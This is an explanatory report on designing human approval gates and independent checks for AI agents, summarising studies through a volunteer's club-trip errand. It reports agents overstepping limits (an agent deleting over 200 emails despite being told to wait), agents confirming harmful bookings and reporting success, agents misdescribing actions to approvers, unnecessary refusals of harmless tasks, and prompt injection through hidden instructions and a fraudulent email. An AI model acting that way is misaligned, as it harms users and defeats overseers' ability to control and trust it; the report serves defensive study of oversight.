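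Ali's remedy is an evidence gate. The reviewer may replace a proposal only if it shows that the proposal breaks the rule and the replacement does not, and an ordinary program verifies both claims against the data. With the gate, the reviewers made none of the correct proposals wrong and still repaired almost as many of the rule-breaking ones. But the gate can also block improvements to proposals that already obey the rule. In a second set of tasks, about choosing project portfolios, it did so for 51% of the rule-abiding proposals that could be better with one model and 87.5% with the other.

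Ali also tried simply letting the reviewer choose whether to keep, replace or escalate a proposal. One model kept all 48 correct proposals, and the other replaced all 48. Instructions alone evidently don't restrain every reviewer. The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the rates won't carry over to current products, but the gate's logic should. On the club trip, a reviewer could be allowed to hold a changed row only if it quotes the reply that contradicts the row, and software could check that the quoted words are in the reply.

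### Shared blind spots

A second opinion adds little if it comes from the same place as the first. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a validator can share the agent's blind spots when it uses the same model, the same context or the same evidence. Each kind of overlap would let through a different mistake on the club trip:

- With the same model, both may take "we'll sit this one out, see you at the next" for a resignation.
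- With the same context, the fraudulent email about the coach company's new bank can fool both.
- With the same summary, the validator reads "deposit paid to the coach company" in the agent's report and has no way to learn that the money went elsewhere.

Shi and DiFranzo checked 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, for evidence of a validator separate from the agent. Only 4 showed one clearly, and another 36 did so partially. By comparison, 40 clearly described the tools through which the agent acts. One person did most of the coding of the documents, and the count measures how often public documents show an independent check rather than whether products have one. Users who want to know whether a product's "built-in review" is independent will usually find no published answer.

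Auto mode's validation is only partly independent. Its classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a Claude model was checking Claude, but the classifier didn't receive the agent's reasoning or sources. In the case of the circular, it would receive the text of the email, including the epilepsy note, but not the reply in which the member asked to keep the epilepsy between the two of them.

### Harm that models recognize when asked

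Overlap between models seems to matter less than one might expect, as long as someone asks the right question with the right material. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which every screen looks harmless and only the combination is dangerous. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the water temperature as 40 °C, and another records that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

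General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi made the harmful booking, or its equivalent, in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the rates fell to between 1.1% and 22%.

The researchers then showed some of the same models the same pages, outside the task, and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning switched on, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. As agents, however, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, and in 81% to 89% of those cases they had answered "stop" when asked separately. Often the agent noted the conflict in its reasoning, confirmed the booking anyway and reported success.

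If the separate answer had been binding, the harmful share would have fallen to between 2% and 10%, but the check would also have wrongly blocked 9% to 15% of the harmless versions. This is a good result for a check that uses the same model, though the researchers had chosen the relevant pages for it.

Asking the agent during the task worked much less well. When Zhou and colleagues interrupted DeepSeek's agent just before the final click and asked whether to go ahead, harmful confirmations fell by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 with it. The agent often objected if the medical fact was on the current page, but rarely if it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. A useful check therefore needs to start fresh with the original documents, rather than rely on asking the agent to confirm at the end of a long task.

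Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of runs, so the leading proprietary models largely avoid this failure, though partly by not acting. Claude Opus 5.5 made no harmful bookings but also stopped unnecessarily in 20.9% of the harmless tasks, and three of the five proprietary configurations finished only 24% to 66% of those tasks.

### A second reading of the sixty replies

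A second model could build its own member list from the sixty replies without seeing the first agent's list. Software would compare the two lists and show the volunteer only the rows that differ.

Suppose each reader misreads one reply in 100, and each reply has only two possible readings. If their errors are independent, the probability that both misread a given reply is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Over sixty replies, the chance that both misread the same reply at least once is about 0.6%, while a single reader has about a 45% chance of misreading at least one. The volunteer would have to look at about one disputed reply instead of all sixty.

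Suppose instead that half of each reader's errors come from oddly worded replies that both misread. Both are then wrong on about one reply in 200, and the chance of an undetected error somewhere in the list is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26%. The second reader still helps, but much less, and the volunteer can't tell from the short list of disputes whether the readers share errors in this way. Using a model from a different company as the second reader might reduce the shared errors, and so might a reply form with a yes/no box, which would leave less to interpret.

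A second reading would not catch the false account number for the coach company, since both readers would copy it from the same fraudulent email. The volunteer would still have to phone the company.

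## Approval gates: when to ask and what to show

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue orders it to stop. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

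The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the real inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the test, and mentions compaction, a summarizing step in which a harness can drop a prohibition. Zhong and colleagues found similar failures among 290 reports of file damage. The agent ignored an instruction in 38, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of a long session.

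Yue's instruction asked for an approval gate but didn't create one. An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until a person says yes, and software outside the agent has to enforce it. Because Yue had only given an instruction, the deletions went ahead unless she stepped in fast enough. A gate would have held them until she clicked, even if the agent had forgotten her instruction and she was far from her computer.

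### Where to put the gate

Some products already adjust how much they ask the user according to risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a similar scale, from a log and a later check for harmless browsing up to a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions.

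For the club trip, assume the agent takes eighty actions. A gate could stand in four places:

| Gate | What the volunteer sees | Prompts | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | Each step as it comes | About 80 | One bad step among many routine ones |
| The plan | The proposed steps, before work starts | 1 | Anything that doesn't exist yet, such as the text of the circular |
| Before an outside effect | The finished list, payment and email | 3 | Errors that don't show in the finished work |
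| Exceptions only | Whatever a rule or a model flags | From none upwards | Whatever it fails to flag |

At about eight seconds per decision, eighty prompts would take the volunteer more than ten minutes, and people who answer many routine prompts catch few of the dangerous ones. A plan is much quicker to read, but a step like "pay the deposit" doesn't include the account number, which the agent will find later. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

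A gate before each outside effect seems the best single choice for this errand, because by then the exact payment and email are ready to review and nothing has left the sandbox. But if the agent misunderstood the task at the start, the volunteer finds out only after the agent has done all the work.

Developers tend to oversee an agent throughout a task. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result.

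### Questions during a run

Judging by their Reddit posts, OpenClaw users dislike questions in the middle of a task. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 73,093 posts about using the agent. Checks before or after a run bothered these users little. One user's agent was arranging guest articles and, following instructions given in advance, pushed back on a topic outside the user's expertise. Another user kept a single rule, that nothing goes out without a human. The complaints were about questions during the run. One user's agent kept asking permission for things the user had just told it to do. Another user ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared.

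Ma and colleagues conclude that a question's burden on the user depends less on how often the agent asks than on whether the question reopens a settled decision and whether the user can answer it. They recommend that an approval apply throughout the scope the user granted, and that requests arrive through the channel the user already uses with the agent, such as a chat app.

The number of posts makes this evidence look stronger than it is. A language model labeled the posts, and the pattern about approvals comes from one researcher's close reading of 40 excerpts. People who post about OpenClaw on Reddit are also early adopters. The broader finding that supervision is a burden has better support. Users got what mattered to them in 29% of the 1,914 posts that were mainly about the effort of supervising, compared with 68% of the 18,646 posts about whether the agent did the task. None of this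 measures whether the unwelcome questions prevented any harm.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had better results when agents paused for checks partway through a task. They asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. In one version, people checked only at the end. In the other, a mathematical model chose when the agent should pause, based on how often the agent made mistakes and how long checking and redoing took. The pauses were preferred by 39 of the 48 people, and they cut the average task time from 265 seconds to 229.

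In the shopping task, a pause for the user to check the work saved time when it reduced the number of steps the agent had to redo. The task had eight steps of about 20 seconds each, and after a mistake the agent had to redo everything from that step on. If step 2 is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent repeats seven steps, which takes about 140 seconds. With a pause after step 4, it repeats only three, which takes about 60 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 7, the same pause only adds time. The results followed this pattern. Total time fell by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, and rose by 4.5% for late ones.

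The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues placed their pauses at chosen moments and showed new work each time, while the OpenClaw users complained about repeated or unreachable questions. The experiment also favored pauses, since six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and it measured time but not harm. For the club errand, the experiment supports asking one early question. If the agent showed how it had interpreted the first ten replies, the volunteer could correct it before it took "off the list" to mean leaving the club.

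The position of the gate may mostly affect what reaches the user. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents and notes that the choice of method changed people's exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

### One simulated day, three designs

The most direct test of gates with ordinary users is Ting Yan's August 2026 study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 US residents, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. Seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass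 or reading the user's private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

Yan compared three designs:

- With per-action approval, the participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model let some actions run and asked about the rest. It let through eight necessary actions and asked about the other three and all seven overreach actions.
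- With user-written rules, the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
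| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing the rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Participants allowed 94% of the necessary actions with per-action approval and 97% with automated review. Completion was also high with the rules.

Automated review sends only exceptions to the user. Here, every overreach action reached the user, but people still approved 46% of them. Seeing eight fewer prompts did not make them refuse more, although 18 short prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. Even with a good filter, someone still has to recognize that a request goes beyond the task.

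When the assistant offered to make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, 88% of participants with per-action approval allowed it, as did 84% with automated review and everyone whose rules led to a prompt. Excluding the call, the blocked shares rise to 68%, 60% and about 45%, and the ranking of the three conditions doesn't change. Fewer participants allowed the other six actions, but refusal was far from universal. With per-action approval, 35% let the assistant read their private messages and 21% let it post publicly that they were away.

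### Rules that say "ask me"

User-written rules blocked the least, mainly because participants rarely decided anything in advance. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

The group faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of these (67%). With per-action approval, people allowed only 40%.

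Part of this gap arose because people who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, which left the more permissive people to answer. But this can't explain the whole gap, because when all 35 people are counted, the assistant was able to read private messages in 19 cases, compared with 12 of 34 under per-action approval. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the study can't show this. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control didn't indicate how well a design protected them.

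People also changed their minds. Before the simulated day, they had answered questions about similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant had said "never" to an overreach action but an "ask" rule later prompted them about it, and they approved it in 24 of these cases.

Reluctance to write strict rules is understandable when the categories are broad, since "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted. But in this study nothing the user had asked for required private information, so "never" would not have blocked any of it, and 23 of 35 still chose "ask". Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would send back to them. The software could also propose narrower rules, for instance to always allow messages to one person after the user has approved several.

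Learning rules from past approvals is risky because some developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* approved out of habit or haste, and a rule based on those approvals would make the carelessness permanent. Yan's version asks the user to confirm the proposed rule, which helps if the user reads it before confirming.

Enforcing rules written in plain language also requires software that can identify what each tool does. Yan built a classifier that categorizes tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each kind of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. Yan assigned the categories by hand for the experiment itself, so its results don't include these errors.

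The study's limits include a single author, scripted actions, and no risk of participants losing real money or data. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, presumably a far higher share than in daily life. Yan assigned the first participants at random but put all later recruits in the group with rules. This probably made little difference, because among the 94 participants from the random phase, the rules still blocked 25 percentage points less than per-action approval and 19 less than automated review. In the full sample, the 20.1-point gap to per-action approval remained significant under the strictest statistical correction, but the 14.5-point gap to automated review just missed significance. The designs also differ in several ways at once, so the study shows that this set of rules worked worse than the alternatives but not that all user-written rules would.

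### Four screens for the same request

A short approval prompt doesn't show where a file came from. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to put the full invoice data in the report.

Their experiment with 80 volunteers, whose results with a conventional prompt appear earlier, compared four screens, each used by 20 people:

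- The conventional prompt gives a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt adds the exact tool, file and recipient.
- The full log adds the user's original instruction and everything the agent did, in order of time.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contains the same facts as the log but organizes them around the result of the action. It quotes the user's instruction, then says in one statement what the file was made from and where it would go. It highlights the events that support this and leaves the verdict to the user.

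In total, participants made 960 decisions.

| Screen | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Replacing the conventional prompt with the full log reduced approvals of malicious requests by 22.5 percentage points. The ledger, which organizes the same facts better, reduced them by a further 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The 95% interval for this further change runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so it is consistent with no effect. The ledger was about five seconds faster than the log, and this difference is a little more certain. When the danger depended on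 a chain of earlier steps, the ledger did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with each.

Better screens also made people refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose the volunteer receives 100 requests, two of them malicious. At the measured rates, a volunteer using the conventional prompt would approve 1.1 of the two malicious requests on average and wrongly refuse about 8 legitimate ones, in 27 minutes. With the ledger, the volunteer would approve 0.5 and wrongly refuse about 14, in 55 minutes. Half the requests the participants saw were malicious, and people would probably be less alert if only two in a hundred were. The fuller screen makes more sense for the three gates of the club errand, where it adds less than a minute in total.

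### The same record, without a person

The software behind the ledger can also block an action by itself if the effect would break the user's instruction. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small language models as agents, running each 120 times on malicious instructions without the block and 120 times with it. The first agent carried out the harmful action in 52 runs (43.3%) without the block and 6 (5.0%) with it. For the second agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. With the block, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

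This result is better than any of the four screens achieved with people, though the tasks and measures differ. It depends on two things that ordinary users may lack, a complete record of the agent's actions and a clear restriction from the user. When part of the record was missing, the software blocked whatever it couldn't judge, and the agent finished only 76.7% of its harmless runs. Without the user's instruction to compare against, the software detected only 30 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, instead of 69, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15 out of 120.

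Hossain and colleagues propose that the software should block clear violations and pass uncertain cases to the person, noting what evidence is missing. The volunteer would then get fewer and more sensible questions. But the software can protect the epilepsy note only if someone has told it that health remarks are for the trip leader alone.

### Faster checks and false confidence

A screen that makes checking easier can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display for checking an agent's answers to research questions. It marked each requirement of the task with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked each point to the relevant step. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new display for four answers and an ordinary record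 of the agent's steps for the other four.

With the new display, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. Participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came only from no longer rejecting correct ones. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

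With twelve people, the size of this effect is very uncertain, but the likely cause is that the researchers based the check marks on the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display still showed a green mark. In the study of silent code defects, Dissanayake and colleagues also found that confidence stayed flat across tasks while the share of defects that people found varied widely. An approval screen should therefore take its facts from the bank, the outbox or the file history, and label anything unconfirmed.

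### What a non-expert can judge

A request to approve a command is the clearest case of a prompt that gives a non-expert no useful information. Zhong and colleagues describe an ordinary command that builds a program from a project containing a malicious component. The prompt shows only the command, while the component reads the user's secret key and changes the computer's settings. A programmer could easily approve this too, but would at least know what kind of thing to worry about.

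People without technical knowledge can judge consequences much better than commands, which is why Yan's categories are money, messages, deletion and private information. Even so, a plain description has limits:

| | What the volunteer can judge from the screen | What the screen alone can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £400 is the deposit and not the full price | Whether the account belongs to the coach company |
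| Recipients | The email goes to members and not to strangers | Whether a member still uses that address |
| Deletion | Three people would disappear from the list, though nobody resigned | Whether a backup exists, unless the prompt says so |
| Privacy | A remark about epilepsy would go to sixty people | Whether an attachment contains more than its name suggests |
| Commands | Very little | What the command will change |

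Users may also understand an action without remembering whether they asked for it. Participants in Yan's study surely knew what buying travel insurance for $12 meant, but at least a third of each group approved it anyway. This supports quoting the user's request next to the action, as the ledger does.

Practitioners consider whether an agent's action can be undone and whether it fits the task, and a non-expert could judge both without programming knowledge. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 people who build software and a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 98% were more willing to grant access if it was read-only, 82% if the environment was isolated, and 81% if the access had clear bounds. Respondents were less willing to approve deletions (69%) or requests that did not fit the task (67%). Interviewees also asked whether they could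 undo an action, and the researchers recommend that prompts tell users this.

Their absolute limits are less useful to the volunteer. In the survey, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% would never give it their email or other personal information. The club errand can't start without the emails. Developers can often keep private data out of an agent's work, but an ordinary user's task often consists of handling it.

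For the deposit, a useful prompt might read: "Pay £400 to the coach company. You asked for a £400 deposit. The account number comes from an email that arrived on Tuesday, and the club has never paid this account. You may not be able to get the money back." This doesn't show whether the account is genuine, but it gives the volunteer a reason to phone before answering. The prompt for the circular could show the full text and highlight every phrase taken from a private reply. Each approval should cover only what was on the screen.

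The "no" button needs as much thought as the "yes" button. An agent that is refused usually looks for another way to finish the task. This helps if the volunteer only wanted the circular reworded, but it is dangerous if the volunteer refused a payment out of suspicion and the agent then finds a card payment link in the same fraudulent email. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. For the deposit, ruling out the approach could mean a button that holds all payments until the volunteer has phoned the company. The software that controls payments, not the agent, would have to enforce the hold.

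## Approval tied to a version

A person approves what the screen shows, and the software acts later. Suppose 34 club members have said by noon that they are coming. The agent prepares a booking for a 49-seat coach, a £400 deposit and a circular with the price per head. The volunteer approves all this at 2 pm, and the payment is due to go out at 5 pm. At 4 pm a member writes that her family of three can't come. The remaining 31 people would fit in the company's 33-seat coach, which needs a deposit of only £350, and the price per head changes too.

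The volunteer's approval is out of date, but the controls described so far may not stop the payment, because the £400 is within the ceiling, the payee is right and the sum matches the original request. If the agent instead rewrites the payment and the circular, it may use the old approval to send a text the volunteer has never seen. Versioned approval prevents this by making a "yes" valid only for the exact version the person saw.

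### Fingerprints, expiry and single use

European rules for remote payments similarly tie the customer's confirmation code to the amount and the payee (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026, *Approve What, Exactly?*). The customer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid.

For an agent's actions, UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, and several research designs follow roughly these steps:

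1. The software freezes the item, such as a payment order or an email, by saving an exact copy in the staging area that nobody can edit.
2. It computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the copy. This is a short string that is always the same for the same content and, for practical purposes, always different if even one digit changes.
3. It shows the person the frozen copy.
4. If the person says yes, it records the approval together with the fingerprint.
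5. Just before the action runs, it computes the fingerprint of what is about to run and compares the two.
6. If they match, it marks the approval as used and runs the action once.
7. If anything differs, it refuses, and the agent has to prepare a new version for approval.

For the deposit, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approver | The volunteer, signed in on their own phone |
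| Action | Pay |
| Target | The coach company's saved account |
| Version | The fingerprint of the £400 payment order |
| Scope | This payment only |
| Expiry | 2:15 pm |
| Used | No |

The slides set the expiry at fifteen minutes, so the volunteer's approval would lapse long before 5 pm and the software would have to ask again. Marking the approval as used before the payment starts prevents an agent restarted after a crash from using it to pay twice. However, a crash may use up the approval before the club has paid anything.

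Kodathala and colleagues examined the approval steps in popular toolkits for building agents. Of the eight toolkits where they could measure whether approval was tied to the exact action, three tied it fully, one did so partly, and four allowed the action to change after the person had approved it.

### The validity condition

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, state precisely when an approval counts. They work at MewDesign, a commercial design product whose software is partly written and tested by agents. Let r be the record of an approval, G the state of the work when the action is about to run, and H(G) the version that exists at that moment. Then

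valid(r, G) ⇔ trusted(r.actor) ∧ r.target = target(G) ∧ r.version = H(G) ∧ allowed(r.action, r.scope) ∧ ¬r.consumed ∧ fresh(r, G)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The approval is valid only if someone entitled to approve gave it for this target and the current version. The action must also be within the approved scope, and the approval must be unused and must not have expired or lapsed for another reason.

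Suppose the agent has changed the payment order to £350 by 5 pm. Even if the approval hasn't expired, r.version = H(G) is false, so the software refuses. But if the agent left the order at £400, the fingerprint still matches, because only the facts behind the order have changed. The last condition, fresh(r, G), can catch this, but only if the software has a record that the payment depends on the number of travelers. The UT Austin slides treat such facts as preconditions. For example, before an agent publishes a quiz, the program checks again that no student has attempted it. For the deposit, the precondition could be that the company's quote and the number of travelers are the same as at 2 pm.

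Pang and colleagues describe a day when the check mattered. An agent recorded a plan at 05:17 and received approval to start work at 08:03. A later request to approve a test release waited 70 minutes for an answer. After the release, a review led to a new version of the code at 14:59, and the system canceled the old approval and test results. It prepared a replacement but stopped again at 15:56 because the automatic checks on the replacement still referred to an earlier state.

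This is a single episode, reported by the people who built the system. They acknowledge that something can still change between the final check and the action. That interval probably lasts seconds rather than hours, so a change is much less likely but still possible.

### Who holds the key

A fingerprint check works only if the agent cannot bypass it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the password or key for the outside action to a small separate program called the commit adapter, much as the web version of Claude Code leaves the real credential with a proxy. In the club errand, an agent working in a browser where the volunteer is logged in to the bank could pay without any approval record, so the agent has to be separated from the bank login first.

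Before acting, the adapter checks four things:

- The steps the agent took passed through the required approval.
- The rules in force are those under which the person approved.
- The item matches the approved fingerprint.
- If the approval is automatic or reuses an earlier decision, the rules allow that.

A reviewer may also edit the item before approving it. The record then contains fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may be sent. The volunteer could delete the epilepsy remark from the circular and approve the corrected text in one step.

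Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the check for missing approvals on 999 artificial workflow plans, and it gave the correct result for every plan. They also recomputed the fingerprints of 252,386 archived items, such as code changes and translations, and all of them matched. These tests show that the bookkeeping works, but they don't measure how much harm the design prevents, and nobody tried to break into the adapter.

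### Checking the result as well as the request

An action can run exactly as approved and still have an effect nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person approves marking an invoice as paid, but the database is set up to add a notification whenever that happens. The command matches its fingerprint and reports success, and the notification stays in the system.

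The program EffectMatch makes a change provisionally, lists everything that changed and compares the list with what the person approved. It makes the change permanent only if the two match. The approval also depends on the state of the task, so approval of a payment lapses if someone later blocks the vendor.

The researchers tested EffectMatch on twelve business tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They planted missing, repeated, altered or extra changes, which led to a wrong result in 117 runs. A conventional workflow, which discards its work only when a tool reports an error, saved all 117 wrong results. EffectMatch saved none of them and kept all 36 correct runs. It added a median of about a thousandth of a second per task.

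This is a strong result, but the researchers had written down the exact correct outcome of each task beforehand. For the club, the software would need a specification that the errand should produce one payment, one circular to the members and no deletions. Payments are also harder because a bank transfer can't be made provisionally. For these, EffectMatch builds the request itself from the approved record, so that the agent can't alter it, and then checks the outcome. If the outcome is wrong or unclear, it stops the later steps but can't recover the money.

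### A screen the agent doesn't write

The fingerprint covers the action, but the person approving it may have read a description of a different one. If the agent writes the approval message, it can describe a harmless payment and submit another. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a program on a separate machine, that creates the approval screen from the action itself. The screen lists every recipient, makes hidden characters visible and puts the agent's own explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted. The user's phone signs the fingerprint, and the gateway runs its stored copy of the action rather than whatever the agent submits later.

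In scripted tests, the gateway stopped every attempt to change an action after approval or to reuse an approval. The screen mattered more when the agent lied about what it was doing. With a simulated approver who compared the screen with the task, 54% of harmful actions went through when the agent wrote the description, and 3% went through with the gateway's screen.

If the simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the gateway's screen was no better, at 54%. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%. Showing only the payee and the amount was also a problem, because those two facts can summarize a payment but not a circular. With an approver who overlooked some differences, 20% of harmful actions went through on that screen, compared with 6% when the screen showed everything.

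Fifteen language models also acted as approvers. They refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's screen. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%. No people took part, so the results show that a truthful screen can help approvers catch harmful requests, but not how many users would benefit.

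### How quickly approvals go out of date

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how long approvals stay correct in five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running, such as a wireless sensor network. They applied a fixed rule to each proposed action at the moment of approval and again, with the action unchanged, eight simulation steps later. The verdict changed in 5.3% to 48.4% of cases, depending on the system.

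These figures include refusals that would have become approvals, which are missed opportunities rather than dangers. The share of approvals that had gone bad is smaller:

| Simulated system | Approvals no longer correct after eight steps | With an estimated expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing resources | 24.7% | 0% |
| Wireless sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| Self-repairing online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
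| Object detection | 6.8% | 0% |
| Job dispatch | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The last column comes from a method that gives each approval its own expiry. It divides the distance to the point where the approval would become wrong by the recent speed of change:

time left ≈ margin ÷ recent change per step

Suppose the volunteer approves the 33-seat coach for 31 people, and the list has lately changed by about one person every two days. The margin is two seats and the speed is half a person per day, so the approval should last about 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 days. The estimate fails if a family of three signs up at once. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that sudden changes can make their method fail.

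In the sensor network, the only system where the effects on performance were compared, a fixed deadline for every approval noticeably reduced performance, while the estimated expiry didn't reduce it at all. A fifteen-minute limit on everything is therefore simple but probably wasteful. The simulations involved no people or errands, and a step has no fixed length in minutes, so the volunteer can't use the percentages to predict how often a "yes" will go out of date. The rate did vary widely with the task.

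### A gate that also stops permitted actions

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested what happens when the rules change while a team of AI agents is working, so that a forbidden action becomes permitted or the reverse. Each of the three methods below faced 240 cases, and the new rules permitted the action in 120 of them.

| Method | Wrong actions carried out | Permitted actions carried out |
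|---|---|---|
| Agents use the old rules | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Agents read the current rules again | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Agents read them again, and a gate checks versions | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

Rereading the rules accounted for nearly all the benefit. The gate stopped one more wrong action, which could easily be chance, and blocked 37 permitted ones. Even with no wrong actions in 240 cases, the true rate could still be a little over 1%.

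The gate accepted an action only if the action's version and origin records were in order, as they were for 170 of the 240 proposals. Much of the loss may therefore come from poor record-keeping by the agents. In a related experiment, agents asked to write their own origin records completed them in 69% of cases, while software that recorded the same facts automatically always did. An approval system for ordinary users should likewise compute the fingerprints itself rather than ask the agent for them.

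After a refusal, the agent also needs a way to continue. In a separate test, the researchers submitted outdated proposals to the gate, told the agents what was wrong and gave them one chance to correct it. The agents recovered none of the 120 permitted actions, while starting again from the current rules recovered all 120. This suggests that the software should discard the £400 deposit order and have the agent prepare a new one from the current list, rather than correct the old one. The experiment tested rules for AI agents, not approvals by people, so the size of the loss may be different there.

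### Which changes should cancel an approval

The strictest rule cancels an approval whenever anything changes, which is safe but tiresome. If an item changes before it runs with probability q, and each new version faces the same risk, the average number of approvals needed is

1 ÷ (1 − q)

The volunteer approves each item about 1.3 times on average when q = 0.25 and twice when q = 0.5. Asking shortly before the action runs reduces q. Otherwise the extra prompts take time and may also make the volunteer less attentive, since people catch less as prompts increase.

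At MewDesign, the system rejected one reviewer's reply because it contained extra words besides the approval phrase. A reply in the exact form came two hours later. An approval button would avoid this delay.

Some changes clearly shouldn't invalidate an approval. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) separates soft features, such as layout and wording, from rigid ones, such as signatures, evidence and the limits on what an agent may access. The proposal is untested, and treating wording as soft seems too lenient for a circular, where changing one letter turns "9 am" into "9 pm". Bindschaedler and colleagues' system is stricter and ignores differences in spacing only if they are listed as irrelevant in the rules for that file type.

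Their data also show the danger of a loose rule. They replayed 236,532 machine translations that people had reviewed before publication, adding a rule that skipped review of short, low-risk passages that passed automatic checks. In about 63% of the additional reviews that the rule skipped, its decision differed from the human reviewer's. Many of the human edits may have been stylistic, but the rule could not tell them from corrections that mattered.

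For the club errand, a reasonable division might be:

| Change after the "yes" | Does the approval lapse? |
|---|---|
| The payee or account number changes | Always |
| The amount rises | Always |
| The amount falls | Yes, unless the volunteer approved "up to £400" for this booking |
| The circular gains a recipient or an attachment | Always |
| The circular's words or numbers change | Yes |
| Only its line breaks or font change | No |
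| A member's phone number changes on the list | No |
| The number of travelers changes | Only if a different coach or price follows |

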